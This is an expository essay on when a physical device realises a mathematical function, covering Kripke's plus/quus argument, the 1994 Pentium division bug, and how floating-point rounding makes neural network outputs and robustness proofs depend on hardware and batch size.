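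Fraser and Miller suggest a different formulation that keeps the usual mathematics. It replaces a position with missing digits by the property of being in some interval, say from 0.3 to 0.4 metres, with no more precise location. They compare this with quantum mechanics, where an electron can lack a definite spin in a given direction. The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that, under mild conditions, assigning definite values to all quantum properties at once contradicts the predictions of quantum mechanics. In the classical case, nothing prevents us from filling in the missing digits. Fraser and Miller conclude that missing digits alone do not make classical mechanics indeterministic, and that Gisin and Del Santo would also have to change the laws of motion to make it so.

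This reply shows that one can add the missing digits consistently, not that they exist, but that is enough for the definition of realising a function to work on either view. If the adder's input voltages have no definite digits beyond the fifteenth decimal place, we can require the output to match the sum within the tolerance for every way of filling in the remaining digits. This changes the largest mismatch by only about 10⁻¹⁵ V. For any continuous function, missing digits have little effect if they come late enough. For the step function, they matter at the threshold, where different ways of filling them in give 0 and 1. The gap around the threshold that gives the comparator time to settle also removes this problem.

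No measurement could support a claim that a device realises a real-valued function with zero tolerance, because the claim would require exact values. Measurements also cannot show that a device realises an uncomputable function rather than a computable one. Let h be the number between 0 and 1 that encodes the halting problem. At a tolerance of 0.05 V, the adder realises both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 0.01h, because the extra term is smaller than the 0.012 V that the tolerance leaves to spare. A polynomial with rational coefficients can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like on a bounded range that includes its endpoints, and a Turing machine can evaluate such a polynomial at rational inputs. So a device that realises a continuous function on such a range with any tolerance to spare also realises a computable one.

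## A pocket calculator and a faulty processor: finite ranges and wrong answers

A pocket calculator avoids the problems of real-valued quantities because it works with whole numbers and groups its voltages into digits. But if you enter 60,000,000 + 50,000,000 on a calculator with an eight-digit display, it shows an error sign, because the sum is above 99,999,999. Addition has an answer for every pair of whole numbers, and the calculator gives the right one for only finitely many pairs. Even those are too many to check, since about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs have a sum that fits the display, and trying one pair per second would take 158 million years.

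People still say that the calculator adds. This claim covers pairs of numbers that nobody has tried and, taken literally, pairs that the calculator cannot handle.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the best-known doubt about such claims in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He defined a function called quus, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In his example, as Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now has to work out 68 + 57. A sceptic asks how this person knows that "+" used to mean plus, which gives 125, rather than quus, which gives 5. All the person's earlier answers fit both functions.

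Kripke's argument was mainly about what people mean by their words, but he also applied it to machines in a long footnote and in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) sets out three difficulties from a transcript of one of these lectures.

Kripke explained that a machine with finite memory, meaning a fixed number of internal states, can add but cannot multiply. To add, it can take one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and it only has to store whether to carry a 1. Two states are enough for numbers of any length, as long as someone feeds in the digits and records the results. To multiply a 1 followed by n zeros by itself in this way, the machine must write 2n zeros and then a 1. The input runs out about halfway through, so the machine must count the remaining zeros using only its internal states. A machine with k states cannot count beyond k, so it fails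 if n is much larger than k.

Another difficulty is that every real machine eventually malfunctions. Burgess describes a function called nultiplication, which gives the product of its inputs if they are below some number N and 0 otherwise. If N has more digits than there are elementary particles in the visible universe, nobody could ever write out all the digits of an input for which nultiplication differs from multiplication.

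Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions only relative to the program it is supposed to run. Burgess considers this the most important step of the argument, because it answers the obvious reply that a multiplying machine would give the product if it did not malfunction. A machine that outputs 0 for large inputs malfunctions as a multiplier but works perfectly as a nultiplier. A physicist who examined it might find a broken wire, but she could not conclude from physics alone that the wire ought to be whole.

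We can ask the calculator's designer, who will say that she meant it to add. But all the sums she has ever worked out also fit some version of quus, so the sceptic can ask what makes her word "add" mean plus. Appealing to her intention therefore moves the question from the machine to her. We can't make the same appeal for a brain unless it had a designer who has told us what it is for.

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, defends Kripke's argument and describes the problem as a circle. We have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we can't recognise a breakdown unless we already know the function. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, extends this to ordinary computers. Any output might be normal operation for one function and a breakdown for another, so watching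 the machine for longer only adds possibilities. He denies that the argument is a weak form of scepticism, which further evidence could answer. He mentions that users might stipulate the function, but leaves open which users could do so.

### What the calculator would do with more memory

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a minor addition to the standard account of computing avoids the problem without circularity. He appeals to what the machine would do if it kept working normally and had all the memory it needed. These two idealisations need separate tests.

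Normal working conditions can be described without mentioning addition. A manufacturer might specify a battery voltage between 2.7 and 3.3 V, a temperature between 0 and 40 °C and no broken connections. Anyone can check these conditions before seeing any output, which avoids Buechner's circle. He could object that the manufacturer chose them because the calculator adds under them, and that someone else might regard a flat battery as normal. That is true, but the calculator may, without contradiction, realise addition under one set of conditions and some other function under another. Physics determines what the calculator does under each set, but not which set deserves the name "normal".

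The memory is harder to deal with, because "add more memory" could mean several different changes. Suppose the calculator has eight identical stages, one for each digit. Each stage adds two digits and any carry from the stage on its right, and passes its own carry to the left. A carry out of the eighth stage turns on the error sign. An engineer could attach a ninth stage to the eighth just as the eighth is attached to the seventh, and move the error sign to the new end. Each further stage added this way would let the machine add longer numbers. But she could also leave the error sign where it is, so that the machine rejects every sum above 99,999,999 however many stages it has, or install a part that outputs 5 whenever the numbers are large.

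The first extension is a better guide to what the present calculator does, because it only repeats connections that already exist. Its description also doesn't mention addition. To realise quus, the machine would need a different kind of connection. Quus gives 20 for 10 + 10 and 5 for 60 + 60, so the last digit is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. The units stage receives two zeros in both cases, so it could produce the right digit only if it also received a signal from the tens. If the calculator has no such connection, more stages of the same kind will give plus and not quus.

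A sceptic can still ask what counts as "the same kind". Burgess considers an answer based on David Lewis's view that some distinctions exist in nature independently of human interests. Plus could then be the right interpretation because it follows a natural distinction and quus doesn't. Burgess doesn't find this credible. Kripke had already objected to a related appeal to simplicity, because nobody had worked out the relevant measure and any human measure would itself need interpreting. Comparing the wiring assumes less, since an engineer only has to be able to tell whether a wire runs from the tens to the units.

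Adding memory cannot extend the calculator's range to all whole numbers, however, because a machine for numbers with more digits than there are particles in the visible universe could not exist. Nobody knows what the laws of nature would have to be for such a machine to work. Stabler's conditional is therefore good evidence about the calculator's design and about larger calculators that someone could build, but it doesn't show that a pocket calculator realises addition for all whole numbers.

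### Only a finite part of addition

One could accept that the calculator realises only addition restricted to a finite set of inputs. Rescorla takes this view of computers in general in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*. Rescorla holds that a physical system implements a computational model only if the model describes it accurately. A model with infinite memory may be useful for describing a desktop computer, as a frictionless surface is useful in physics, but the computer does not literally realise it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can extend a computer's memory, but not indefinitely.

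The definition of realisation that we used for the voltage adder gives the same result. The admissible range consists of the pairs whose sum is at most 99,999,999, and on that range the calculator realises addition. It also realises the function that returns the sum when the sum is at most 99,999,999 and returns 5 otherwise. Both claims are true because the two functions are identical on the admissible range.

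Restricting the function to the calculator's range removes the alternatives that differ from addition only outside that range, but not those that differ inside it. For example, one function gives 5 for 31,415,926 + 27,182,818 and the ordinary sum for every other pair. If nobody has tried that addition, this function fits every test so far. The restriction also doesn't explain why a manufacturer can use the same design for a ten-digit model.

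Rescorla's account also does not settle what a malfunction is. His conditions require that a system reliably follow the model's rules, and that it start in the right state unless something interferes or malfunctions. He wants to clarify realisation as a basic concept, without defining it in other terms. That aim allows him to mention malfunction, but his conditions don't answer someone who, like Kripke, asks what makes something a breakdown.

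### Which idealisations are harmless

In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan defends idealisation against the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who argues that computational models cannot be literally true of brains. Her example is David Marr's theory of early vision, which says that part of the visual system finds edges by computing how quickly the light intensity changes across a smoothed image. Real neurons are noisy, so they never compute this function exactly. Egan replies that the theory is still approximately true and describes the real causal organisation that enables the animal to detect edges. If noise prevented such descriptions from being literally true, laptops would not compute either.

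This is convincing for noise, because a tolerance can state how far the outputs may depart from the function. It doesn't work the same way for an infinite range, because the sums the calculator gets right, however many there are, are never close to all of them. A description of how the calculator works, with each stage adding two digits and passing on a carry, can still be approximately true. Egan's account therefore supports the comparison of wiring better than it supports the claim that the calculator realises addition on every pair.

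An idealisation is harmless if we can describe what it leaves out without mentioning the function, and can say how much difference the omission makes. Ignoring a disturbance of 0.1 V between two logic gates is harmless if their noise margin is 0.4 V. Imagining extra stages is harmless when explaining the calculator's design, but not when predicting what it will display for 60,000,000 + 50,000,000. Setting aside outputs merely because they are wrong is never harmless, because any device would then realise any function.

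### The Pentium's missing table entries

In 1994 Intel's new Pentium processor gave wrong answers while running within the manufacturer's operating conditions. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found that three computers with the processor divided 1 by 824,633,702,441 incorrectly, while his older computers got it right. The engineer Tim Coe soon found a much larger error. The quotient 4,195,835/3,145,727 is 1.333820 to six decimal places, but the Pentium returned 1.333739.

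The Pentium divides by a method called SRT, which resembles long division in base 4 but allows the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, describes it with a short formula. If d is the divisor, p_k the current remainder and q_k the next digit, the new remainder is

p_(k+1) = 4(p_k − q_k d),

and the quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 and so on. To divide 1.875 by 1, the chip might choose 2 as the first digit. This leaves −0.125, which becomes −0.5 after multiplication by 4. The digit −1 then leaves 0.5, which becomes 2, and the digit 2 leaves nothing. The quotient is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. Choosing 0 as the second digit would also have worked, with −2 as the third. Because of this slack, the chip can choose each digit by looking up the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor in a table.

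Later digits can correct an earlier choice only within a limit, because they can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. The remainder must therefore never exceed 8/3 of the divisor d. In five places near this limit, the table contained 0 where it needed 2. If the remainder is just below (8/3)d and the chip uses 0, nothing is subtracted and the next remainder is almost four times the limit, which is too large for later digits to correct.

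Accounts differ on how the entries went missing. Intel attributed the loss to a script that omitted a few entries when copying the table into the hardware (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*). *Pentium FDIV bug*, a page from Earlham College, puts the number at five out of 1,066. *The Pentium Problem* mentions a rival claim that someone had wrongly proved that the chip would never use these entries.

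Ken Shirriff later read the table from the chip's transistors under a microscope. He reports in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) that 16 of the table's 2,048 entries are missing, though only five of these can cause a wrong answer. The pattern of missing entries fits a mathematical mistake. To save time, the chip uses an estimate of the remainder to look up an entry. This estimate can be an eighth too low, so some boundaries in the table have to be an eighth lower. The upper boundary should have stayed where it was, but Intel apparently lowered it too. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected this from the chip's behaviour. Shirriff's evidence is stronger, because a copying error would be unlikely to follow the wrong boundary so closely.

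The chip almost never reaches the five bad entries among the 2,048 in its table. Edelman shows that it can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if binary places 5 to 10 of the divisor are all 1s. According to Microprocessor Report (1994), Intel put the error rate for random inputs at 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one division in nine billion, and got consistent results from more than a trillion test cases.

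### Bad division or another function?

A flawed Pentium always gave the same wrong quotient for the same two numbers, so it perfectly realised the function determined by its table and circuits. When it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 gave 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. Pratt shows that such a discrepancy is always very close to either a power of two or three times a power of two.

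The chip also realised division if the tolerance is wide enough. Its largest relative errors were about 2⁻¹⁴, or 0.006%, so at a tolerance of 0.01% it divided correctly throughout its normal range. It failed to meet the much stricter tolerance in IEEE 754, the 1985 standard that computer makers had agreed on for floating-point numbers (binary numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and a movable point). Under the standard's ordinary rounding, the result of a division must be the available number closest to the exact quotient. In the 32-bit format, a quotient between 1 and 2 may therefore be wrong by at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. The Pentium's quotient for 4,195,835/3,145,727 was wrong by 0.00008, more than a thousand times as much. An answer of 0.33333334 for 1/3 meets the standard, because it is the closest available number rounded to eight decimal places.

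The standard already covers every pair of inputs, so nobody has to ask the designers what they intended. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what the committee that wrote the standard meant by "quotient". But Intel, its critics and the makers of other processors all agreed on how to work out a quotient, so they had a common way to settle any particular case.

The designers' intentions would be a less definite criterion, because they intended the chip both to contain a particular table and to divide correctly. The Pentium contains a circuit that checks its table with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the entries. Shirriff points out that this test could not catch the fault, because it checked the table against the intended values, which were themselves wrong. If he is right about the cause, the chip contained the intended table but did not always divide correctly.

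Tucker's account in *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018) fits this case well. On this account, a device miscomputes when it computes one function but should compute another. What it computes depends only on its internal organisation, while what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intention, the device's evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A device with a dead battery is not miscomputing, because it is not computing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Miscomputing Individualistically*, Tucker criticises Piccinini and others for treating every malfunction of a computing device as a miscomputation.

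On this account, the flawed Pentium computed its own function and should have computed the one in the standard. Oddly, this means it miscomputed even when it divided 6 by 3 and returned 2, because it was still computing the wrong function. It seems better to say that the chip had a fault all along but made an error only when an output fell outside the tolerance. Tucker also assumes, for simplicity, that a device always does what its organisation disposes it to do. His account therefore explains design faults more easily than the random breakdowns Kripke discussed.

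Shirriff describes chips of an earlier Intel processor, the 386, that sometimes gave wrong results in 32-bit multiplication at certain temperatures, voltages and clock speeds. Because the two numbers being multiplied did not determine the output, these chips did not perfectly realise any function of those numbers. Intel labelled them "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them for 16-bit programs. The label narrowed the admissible range to inputs that the chips could process correctly, without changing the chips themselves.

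Programmers could do something similar for the Pentium. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler wrote a procedure that recognises risky divisors and multiplies the dividend and divisor by a suitable constant before dividing. The quotient stays the same, but the chip never reaches a bad entry. With this procedure, a computer with a flawed Pentium could realise division to the required accuracy.

### Tests, proofs and knowledge of the mechanism

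Nobody could test every division. Pratt counts about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of inputs in the 64-bit format, leaving out exponents, which don't affect the fault. Testing them all would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years at two million divisions per second, which is roughly the rate his figures imply. The table shows how likely a random sample is to expose the fault if one division in nine billion is wrong.

| Random divisions | Time needed | Chance of at least one error |
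|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Half a second | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 8 minutes | 11% |
| 10 billion | 83 minutes | 67% |
| 100 billion | 14 hours | More than 99.99% |

A day of random testing on a finished chip would almost certainly have found the fault. But 100 billion correct random divisions would only have shown that errors were rare among random inputs, and real inputs are not random. Sharangpani and Barton estimated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, reduced each by a millionth, and found that about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Shirriff considers such numbers contrived and thinks Nicely was probably the only person to notice the fault in real work. Pratt's result still shows that an error rate means little without a description of the inputs.

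Testers can also choose inputs where mistakes are most likely. Edelman recommends a program by William Kahan that does this by concentrating on values near the boundaries in the table. Another strategy is to write tests that use every part of the design. Pratt points out that this would probably have missed the fault, because nobody writes a test for a table entry that they believe the chip can never reach.

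A correct proof can cover every input, but Pratt warns that proofs checked by hand create false confidence, because people who trust a proof see little reason to have a computer check it. Edelman describes Randal Bryant's automatic method for verifying that the table always keeps the remainder within its limit. This method must take into account that some entries at the bottom of the Pentium's table are never used, or it might reject a correct table.

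A proof about the design also can't rule out a broken transistor in a particular chip. The 13-bit checksum helps detect such faults, because a randomly corrupted table would pass only about once in 8,000 cases. The proof would show that the intended table is right, and the checksum would give good evidence that the chip contains it. Intel's eventual repair made the proof easier by filling all the unused entries in the upper part of the table with 2, so the chip no longer depended on where that part ended.

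Coe's work is the best example of how knowing a device's mechanism can help predict its errors. Andreas Kaiser had found 23 numbers whose reciprocals the Pentium got wrong. From patterns in these errors, Coe worked out that the chip divided in base 4 and stored its carries separately, and he built a model of the divider. With this model he predicted most of the known errors and found much larger ones, including the error in 4,195,835/3,145,727. He could not have found these from a list of past results alone, because past results give no information about new inputs unless someone assumes a mechanism or a pattern.

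Even a successful model can be wrong about the inside of a device. Coe guessed that the table had only six columns, and Pratt found that the errors were compatible with both this and the 16 columns in Intel's description. Shirriff examined the transistors and showed that Coe's guess was wrong. But Shirriff is puzzled by the chip's adder, which appears to have eight bits where the one in Coe's model has seven. When he simulates the division with eight bits, the fault disappears.

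Knowing how the calculator works makes it far easier to test. Each of its eight stages receives one of 100 pairs of digits, with or without a carry, so each stage has 200 possible inputs. If the stages affect one another only through the carries, 1,600 tests of individual stages are enough to cover all 5 × 10¹⁵ sums and to rule out the function that gives 5 for 31,415,926 + 27,182,818. But the tests would miss a hidden wire that changes the units digit when certain digits appear elsewhere, so someone also has to inspect the connections.

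## A neural network on different hardware: rounding and the function computed

IEEE 754, the standard that the flawed Pentium failed to meet, fixes the rounded result of each addition, multiplication or division. It doesn't specify the order in which a program adds a long list of numbers, and the order can change the total. Much of a neural network's computation consists of such sums, because each neuron adds up many products of inputs and weights. Researchers write a network as a formula on real numbers, where the order of addition makes no difference. Two computers that evaluate the formula in floating-point arithmetic may add in different orders, and can then give different outputs for the same weights and input, even if every operation meets the standard.

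### Why the order matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 23 binary digits after its leading 1. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are therefore 2⁻²³ apart, or about 0.00000012. The gap doubles at every power of two, and around 100 million it is 8. As a result, these two sums differ in 32-bit arithmetic:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

In the second sum, the bracket equals exactly −99,999,999, which the format cannot represent. It rounds to −10⁸, the nearest number available, so the 1 is lost before the large numbers cancel.

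*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a milder example. It adds the numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the computed sums take 102 different values, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

The errors are larger in the 16-bit formats that most language models use to save memory. Two of these are BF16, which has only 7 binary digits after the leading 1, and FP16, which has 10. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can change the result in BF16, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is more than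 half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives about 1.0078. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

### What changes the order

Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. If a neuron has 4,096 products to add, one core can add them all in sequence, or four cores can add 1,024 each and then combine their subtotals. The choice often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can handle whole sums. With a small batch, the software splits each sum between several cores so that fewer are idle. The order in which a server adds the numbers for one request can therefore depend on how many other requests it is processing.

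The result also depends on the chip and the software library. Libraries contain many versions of the matrix multiplication routine and select one based on the chip and the problem size. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest version on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same version on all three chips for only 3 of 9 problem sizes. Repeating it on a single chip changed the choice for one of the nine, because small timing variations reversed the ranking of nearly equal candidates. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a new release of the library can also change the order of operations.

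Some differences lie inside the chip. Tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply small blocks of numbers, add several products in one step, using rounding rules that NVIDIA doesn't document. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) infers these rules from tests and finds that the A100 and the L40S keep one more bit than the older V100 when they line up numbers for addition. But GPUs with matching tensor cores can still give different results. When Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through NVIDIA's standard library in 32-bit arithmetic, the A100 and the L40S gave different results for all seven. Between 88% and 99% of the output numbers differed, although by at most five millionths of the output's scale.

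Many people, including Yuan and colleagues, have attributed the differences to timing, believing that a GPU adds subtotals in whatever order its cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. Some GPU routines do depend on timing, but running a language model doesn't normally involve them. The dispute doesn't affect Yuan and colleagues' measurements, which compare different setups rather than repeated runs of one.

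A server of this kind realises a function of the whole batch of requests, so it would give the same outputs if exactly the same batch came again. It doesn't exactly realise any function of one user's request alone, a defect it shares with Intel's unreliable 386 chips.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This procedure has no random step, so the same question should always get the same answer.

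Near ties prevent this. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model in one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another setup it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model continued the text with "know" in the first setup and "have" in the second, so its inputs differed from then on. In the chain of adders, errors grew a little at each stage, whereas here a rounding error usually has no effect on the text, but if it reverses a near tie, everything that follows may change.

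Long answers are therefore much more likely to diverge than short ones. If each token had an independent chance of one in a thousand of switching, two answers would differ about 10% of the time at 100 tokens, 63% of the time at 1,000 tokens, and almost certainly at 10,000 tokens.

Errors can also grow inside the network before it chooses a token. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, followed small disturbances through a model's layers and found that the early layers either amplify them rapidly or remove them completely. Disturbances below a threshold that depends on the input vanish, and the output stays constant. Above the threshold, rounding errors dominate until the change in the input is large enough for its effect to outweigh them.

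### Repeated answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At that point 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are true.

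The laboratory then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add long lists of numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were now identical, which is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the differences. The fix slows the software, because it can no longer use the fastest order for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved routine.

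### Twelve setups and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the hardware affects a model's results. They ran four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, in twelve setups, each with one of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and a batch size of 8, 16 or 32. The models always chose the most probable token. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers.

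| Format | Gap between numbers just above 1 | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length | Average position of the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0078 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens | token 46 |
| FP16 | 0.00098 | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens | token 430 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000012 | 0 | 0 | no difference |

The often-quoted 9% is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. With twelve setups and 30 problems, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means the best setup solved at least six more problems than the worst. Someone comparing two models on different hardware could easily mistake a difference of this size for a better model.

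But AIME is a very small test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model in BF16 gave diverging texts for 99.6% of the problems, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was about one percentage point. Most of the divergences either didn't affect whether the answer was right or cancelled out over the whole test. The accuracy of the two models that don't reason at length also varied less on AIME, where it varied by under two points. Their answer lengths varied far less too, though this may be partly because the experiment allowed them 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models 32,768.

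Even 32-bit arithmetic doesn't guarantee identical texts. On a set of hard programming problems, 24% of the DeepSeek model's answers still diverged. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. This method uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation and is nearly as consistent.

### Later repairs

LayerCast makes rounding errors small enough that they rarely reverse a tie. Cooper and colleagues fix the order of addition so that it depends only on the size of the matrices, not on the chip. Their method avoids tensor cores for these sums and uses only operations whose results IEEE 754 specifies exactly. In all seven test multiplications, the A100, L40S and H100 produced identical bits. The method is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the matrix multiplications in the network's linear layers,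 so the results of other parts, such as the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another, might still differ between chips.

Batch-invariant routines slow inference less than they did in the first version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models, compared with 61.5% for the original. But one user's need for a repeatable answer can still slow down everyone on a busy server, and in a test with eleven simultaneous requests, *LLM-42* (2026) found that it reduced the whole system's output by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes generating text the fast way, checking it against a repeatable calculation, and going back wherever the two disagree. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary, and fills up batches to a fixed size instead.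 These methods are all for text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found similar batch effects in models that generate images, and reported no known comparable fix that had been evaluated for them.

Soft Thinking, a newer reasoning method, feeds a blend of possible tokens back into the network at each step instead of choosing one, so small numerical differences can pass directly from one step to the next. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) tested it on 256 school-level mathematics problems, and 21% of the answers changed when the batch size went from 16 to 8. When both runs received the same recorded blends, only 6% changed. The model was unreliable in this test, answering at most 30% of the problems correctly. In another test, where two models answered 90 and 96 of 96 questions correctly, changing the layout of the calculation altered no answers.

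### A proof about the wrong function

Rounding also affects attempts to prove that a network is safe. A common goal is robustness, which means that no change smaller than a stated size to an input alters the network's classification. For an image, this might mean that slightly brightening some pixels can't make the network classify a 3 as an 8. Programs called verifiers try to prove this for every such change, but most analyse the formula on real numbers, without rounding.

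Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such a proof can fail for the program that runs. They found images that a verifier had declared safe, although the running network classified a nearby image differently. They also noted that nobody had clearly defined the network's computation at the level of bits. For one type of layer, they considered five implementations, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs, and each produced different rounding errors.

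Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity conclude in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a deployed network is a different mathematical object from its formula. If the order of addition can vary, a single input has a set of possible outputs, and a proof has to cover all of them. Even careful interval arithmetic can miss some of them. For example, an interval calculation that follows the first of the two sums above gives exactly 1 and misses the 0 that a computer gets from the second. None of the verifiers they tested covered every way the program might run.

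Szász and colleagues deliberately altered their networks to expose this gap, so their results don't show how often ordinary networks are affected. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined three ordinary image classifiers with a verifier whose own calculations are exact. For input changes of the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, he found no test image with a false guarantee. False guarantees occurred only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. This safety depends on the rounding errors being tiny. The verifier doesn't check that they are, and someone who controls the weights can make them large.

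The verifier in Murray's study checks whether m > Lε, where m is the winning class's score minus a rival's score and L is the fastest rate at which this margin can change as the input changes. If so, no input change of size ε or less can put the rival ahead. A program in floating-point arithmetic has no such rate, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the network's mathematical formula and calculates a separate limit on the rounding errors.

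In a simple version of this idea, suppose rounding changes the margin by at most D for every input within ε of the original. The computed margin must then exceed Lε + 2D, since it may be too high by D at the original input and too low by D at the changed one. If L = 1.2, ε = 0.3 and the computed margin is 0.5, the guarantee holds for the running program when D is below 0.07.

Murray's method takes milliseconds per input and, on most of the networks he tested, loses few of the guarantees that hold for the formula. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program that issues the guarantees is unverified.

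Using whole numbers can also avoid the problem, as Jia and Rinard suggest. Adding them gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits the format.

### What floating-point networks can represent

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that floating-point networks can be provably robust despite the gap between formula and program. For any function f whose inputs lie between −1 and 1, and for most common types of neuron, there is a floating-point network that outputs the value of f, rounded to the nearest available number, for every floating-point input in that range. Interval arithmetic applied to this network gives the exact smallest and largest outputs over any box of inputs. So if an ideal classifier is robust, some floating-point network makes the same classifications and has a simple proof of robustness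 that holds for the program itself.

The classical theorems about networks on real numbers are weaker in one respect, because they guarantee only an approximation, and only for continuous functions. A floating-point network can match even a step function exactly, because it has finitely many possible inputs. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, so a function of one such number can be written as a table with that many entries.

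Rounding can let a network compute functions that it could not compute on real numbers. On real numbers, a network that only multiplies by weights and adds can produce only straight lines and flat planes. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, (x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ rounds x to a multiple of 8, so an input of 3 gives 0 and an input of 5 gives 8. Hwang and colleagues prove that networks can use such rounding to compute any rounded function without the non-linear step that neurons normally apply to their totals.

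Their theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. Training might not find it, and it might be too large to use. They note that the best provably robust networks classify less than 63% of the images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard test, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. The theorem also assumes that the computer adds strictly from left to right and rounds each neuron's response perfectly.

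*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removes both assumptions, though its result concerns exact representation and not proofs of robustness. It allows any order of addition and small errors in the neurons' responses. A network can then represent every function only if its first layer can give different outputs for any two different inputs. Neurons that apply a correctly rounded cosine fail this condition, but most types in practical use meet the requirements. The theorem takes the order of addition as given, so it doesn't guarantee that one set of weights will compute the same function on two machines that add in different orders.

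### Three candidates for the model's function

The real-valued formula is the easiest candidate to state. A trained model's weights are floating-point numbers with finitely many digits, unlike the infinitely long weights that let Siegelmann and Sontag's networks solve uncomputable problems. The model's weights and the network's design together define one exact function. Unlike the adder's gain, the weights don't have to be measured. The formula is the natural choice for explaining how a network works or for comparing designs, because it stays the same when the network runs on a different GPU. But no ordinary GPU reproduces the formula's values exactly, so a proof about the formula applies to a running program only with an additional bound like Murray's.

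An engineer needs one machine's exact bit-level function to find a fault, and an auditor needs it to replay a decision. It also matters in training by trial and error, where one program generates answers and another adjusts the weights. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, small numerical differences between the two programs made training collapse unless the researchers corrected for them. When they agreed bit for bit, training ran smoothly without a correction.

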